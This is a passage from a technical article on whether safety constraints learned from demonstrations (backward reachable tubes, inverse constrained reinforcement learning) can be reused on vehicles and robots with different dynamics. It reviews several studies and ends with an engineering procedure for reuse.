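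They are right about the opposite transfer, from the weak car to the strong one. The strong car can do everything the weak car can, so it can stay outside the weak car's tube by braking at 4 m/s². Recomputing therefore leaves that tube unchanged, including the unnecessary 25 m. In general, recomputing gives the new machine's exact BRT if and only if that BRT contains the old machine's BRT.

Often neither system's BRT contains the other's. Suppose car A brakes at 8 m/s² but cannot swerve, while car B brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 0.75 seconds to swerve round a post. At 20 m/s, A must start braking at least 25 m from the post, but B can start swerving as late as 15 m from it. At 5 m/s, A can stop within 1.6 m, but B needs about 2.6 m even if it brakes and swerves at once. A's constraint is therefore too cautious for B at high speed and too permissive at low speed. Recomputing the BRT for B from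 A's constraint corrects only the low-speed error.

#### Finite horizons and learning errors

The third property needs an infinite horizon. For the car with b = 8 at 20 m/s, the one-second tube extends 16 m from the wall. Applying the one-second operator again extends it to 24 m, because the two horizons add, which is still short of the full 25 m.

Recomputing also enlarges false alarms. If a learned constraint wrongly includes a patch of open road, the solver treats the patch as a wall and adds the full stopping distance in front of it, which is 50 m for the weak car at 20 m/s. If the constraint misses part of the failure set, recomputing cannot restore the missing part.

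A planner that ignores momentum can violate a constraint even when it knows the failure set exactly, so knowing the failure set does not replace computing the BRT. In the maze tests of Zhang and colleagues, one planner used the true obstacle map to find a route through the free cells, and a simple controller steered the vehicle along it. The vehicle cut corners and spent between 1.8 and 6.0 per cent of its time inside obstacles in three of the four mazes.

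### What transfer experiments have tested

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. It then used that constraint to train an Ant with two legs disabled and a simple Point robot that had to move in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance. When trained under constraints from two comparison methods, they earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints, which suggests that those constraints forbade too much. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated both transfers, with slightly more reward and slightly fewer violations than an earlier maximum-entropy method.

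We cannot tell from these results whether the learned constraint was the failure set or the Ant's BRT. The new policy is trained on the damaged Ant, so it accounts for that robot's real dynamics, as the planner did for the weak car. Since the intact Ant can do everything the damaged one can, both constraints would lead to the same best policy. Learning the constraint from the damaged Ant and applying it to the intact one would be a better test, because only the BRT would then make the robot too cautious.

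*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a task reward and a leftover constraint together from demonstrations of a robot handling one object, then reuses the constraint with objects that have different dynamic properties. As with weaker brakes, learning a new policy matters most when the new object is harder to control.

Yue and colleagues prove theorems about transferring a constraint between environments. A transferred hard constraint prevents an action if, in both the old and the new environment, that action would earn more than the expert's but break the constraint. In the move from strong to weak brakes, this guarantee covers the region that both drivers have to avoid, but not the other 25 m that only the car with weak brakes has to avoid at 20 m/s. A second theorem bounds the loss of reward, and the bound grows as the two sets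 of dynamics become less alike.

Their main experiments used four grid worlds in which the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the reward at the goal increased. The transferred constraints kept costs at zero and matched the expert's reward, whereas transferred reward corrections led to violations. But the added noise changes only how often each move happens, not which moves are possible. The states from which a controller cannot rule out failure therefore stay the same, so these grid worlds do not test a change in the BRT.

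### Recovering the original failure set

A constraint equal to the failure set could be reused on any machine that computes its own BRT from it. Several methods can infer a constraint closer to the failure set, but each needs more than ordinary demonstrations from one machine.

#### Intersecting several constraints

As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Every BRT contains the failure set, so if the constraints are learned perfectly, their intersection contains it too.

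How close the intersection's edge comes to the wall depends on the most agile machine. For cars that brake at 4, 6 and 8 m/s², the learned edges at 20 m/s are 50, 33.3 and 25 m from the wall. The intersection is the same as the third car's set, so the first two cars add nothing. To bring the edge within 1 m of the wall, one car would have to brake at 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. Combining machines with different strengths helps more. The intersection for cars A and B is smaller than either BRT because it reflects B's swerving at high speed and A's braking at low speed.

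More data from the same machines cannot improve on the intersection without an extra assumption, because any set between the failure set and the intersection would produce the same behaviour on every machine. Yue and colleagues cite work that identifies a shared reward from several experts whose dynamics differ enough, but identifying a constraint also requires one of the machines to be agile enough to come close to failure and still escape.

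Intersection also reduces false alarms but misses more failure states, because it keeps a state only if every constraint flags it. The reduction in false alarms helps with safe states that some experts never visit. If each of five constraints independently misses 2 per cent of the failure set, their intersection misses 9.6 per cent.

#### Leaving the dynamics out of the inputs

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the braking car, this could mean using only position, which recovers p ≤ 0 if the driver sometimes creeps up to the wall. An engineer who has already learned a constraint on both position and speed can get a similar result by taking its position limit at the lowest speed in the data. At 1 m/s, the tube of the car with b = 8 extends only 6 cm from the wall. Both approaches assume the rule concerns position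 alone, so they would miss a speed limit.

Position can still carry information about the dynamics. Suppose the expert is a vehicle that cannot stop or reverse, in a car park with a dead-end alley too narrow for it to turn round in. The expert never enters the alley, because it could not get out without crashing. A constraint on position alone then forbids the whole alley, even to a small robot that could drive in and back out. Qadri and colleagues therefore also require the new machine to be able to match the expert's behaviour. For the constraint to transfer in this example, the expert would also have to be able to do what the new machine can.

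Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested this idea with labelled failures instead of demonstrations. They learned a cost function on the simple Point robot, leaving out inputs about the robot's own body, and reused it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, without collecting new labels. This is the most direct evidence that a learned cost function can transfer between very different robots, but the labels provided information about failures that safe demonstrations lack.

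The way Chirra and colleagues label data can make the learned cost depend on the system's dynamics. An evaluator marks a segment of a trajectory as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and every state in the segment inherits that label. The learned cost then marks a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not crashed, but most segments that contain this state also contain the crash, so the cost would probably mark it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that such errors are certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. Leaving speed out of the cost's inputs also helps, because slower cars pass the same position safely.

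#### Finding states that must be unsafe

When the dynamics are known, constraints can be inferred more cautiously. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) also uses its integer programme to test individual grid cells. The test assumes that a cell is safe and checks whether any unsafe set still fits the demonstrations and the better trajectories. If none does, the cell must be unsafe. The failure set itself fits the evidence, so a cell that belongs to every fitting set also belongs to the failure set. The test therefore does not mark a state as unsafe merely because failure is inevitable from it, provided that the grid lines up with the obstacle and the trajectories skip no cells.

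However, the test finds only part of the failure set. Chou and colleagues prove that in discrete time the cells it can identify lie in an outer shell no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step. A better trajectory proves that a particular state is unsafe only if all its other states are known to be safe, so the unsafe state must be one step from a safe one. Along a long straight edge, there may be no shorter route with only one state inside the obstacle, which leaves gaps in the shell. A filter that relied on the shell could let a machine drive through these gaps.

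A 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle had 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. Four safe demonstrations reduced these to 256, and the better trajectories reduced them to three, which no task could separate. Chou and colleagues also tested a point robot, a vehicle with momentum and a Dubins car, but they learned each system's constraint from that system's own demonstrations, so the tests did not involve reuse. The guarantee for the Dubins car was very weak because it allowed an error as large as the distance the car could cover in 14.1 seconds.

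#### Learning a logical rule

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints as temporal logic formulas, which can include operators such as "always" and "until". It generates candidate formulas by combining and changing existing ones, and keeps those that every demonstration satisfies and that rule out as many of the learner's trajectories as possible. In one navigation task, the robot had to stay more than 0.2 from red areas, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

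Cho and colleagues reused the formulas in new situations and trained a new policy for each. They rearranged the coloured areas, replaced a flat surface with a wavy one, and tilted a hole for a peg by up to 90 degrees after training on tilts of at most 10. Policies trained with the five comparison methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, with one exception. Policies trained with the logical formulas broke it less often on every task, but still did so in 63.3 per cent of runs on the peg task. Many of these violations seem to come from policies that also broke the learned formula. In an example that counted only runs obeying the formula, the violation rate on the peg task was 11.2 per cent.

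The comparison methods received the same features, such as the distance to the nearest red area, so these features alone were not enough for transfer. Three of the methods could not learn the order of events. The other two could learn the stages of a task, but they often missed either its goal or the constraint. The robot never changed, and in the navigation task it had no momentum, so its BRT was almost the same as the failure set. The experiments support reusing a rule in a new layout, but they do not show whether it would transfer to a robot with different control authority.

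### A procedure for reuse

An engineer who wants to reuse an inferred constraint can proceed as follows:

1. Record the source with the constraint. This includes the machine's dynamics and control limits, the disturbances during the demonstrations, the inputs and threshold of the constraint, and the range of positions and speeds that the experts covered. Without this record, nobody can tell whether an edge at 50 m reflects weak brakes, a cautious driver or a real rule about distance.
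2. Compare control authority. If the new machine has only some of the old one's controls and faces the same or stronger disturbances, an exact constraint becomes the right one after recomputing. If the new machine has more authority, the constraint is safe but too cautious, and new demonstrations or a reading at low speed may reduce the excess. If each machine is better at something, both problems can occur.
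3. Recompute the BRT with the new machine's dynamics and disturbances, using the learned set as the failure set. Extend the horizon until the BRT stops growing. For a system with too many dimensions for a grid, train a new policy or a new safety value function under the constraint. Do not install the old constraint directly as a last-moment filter.
4. Test on both sides of the new boundary, at several speeds and with the worst expected disturbances. For the car with b = 4 at 20 m/s, a crash from 51 m would show that the set is too small, and a safe stop from 49 m that it is too large. These tests need someone to recognise failures, because the inferred constraint cannot check itself. For a statistical bound on the failure rate near the boundary, draw the starting states from that region.
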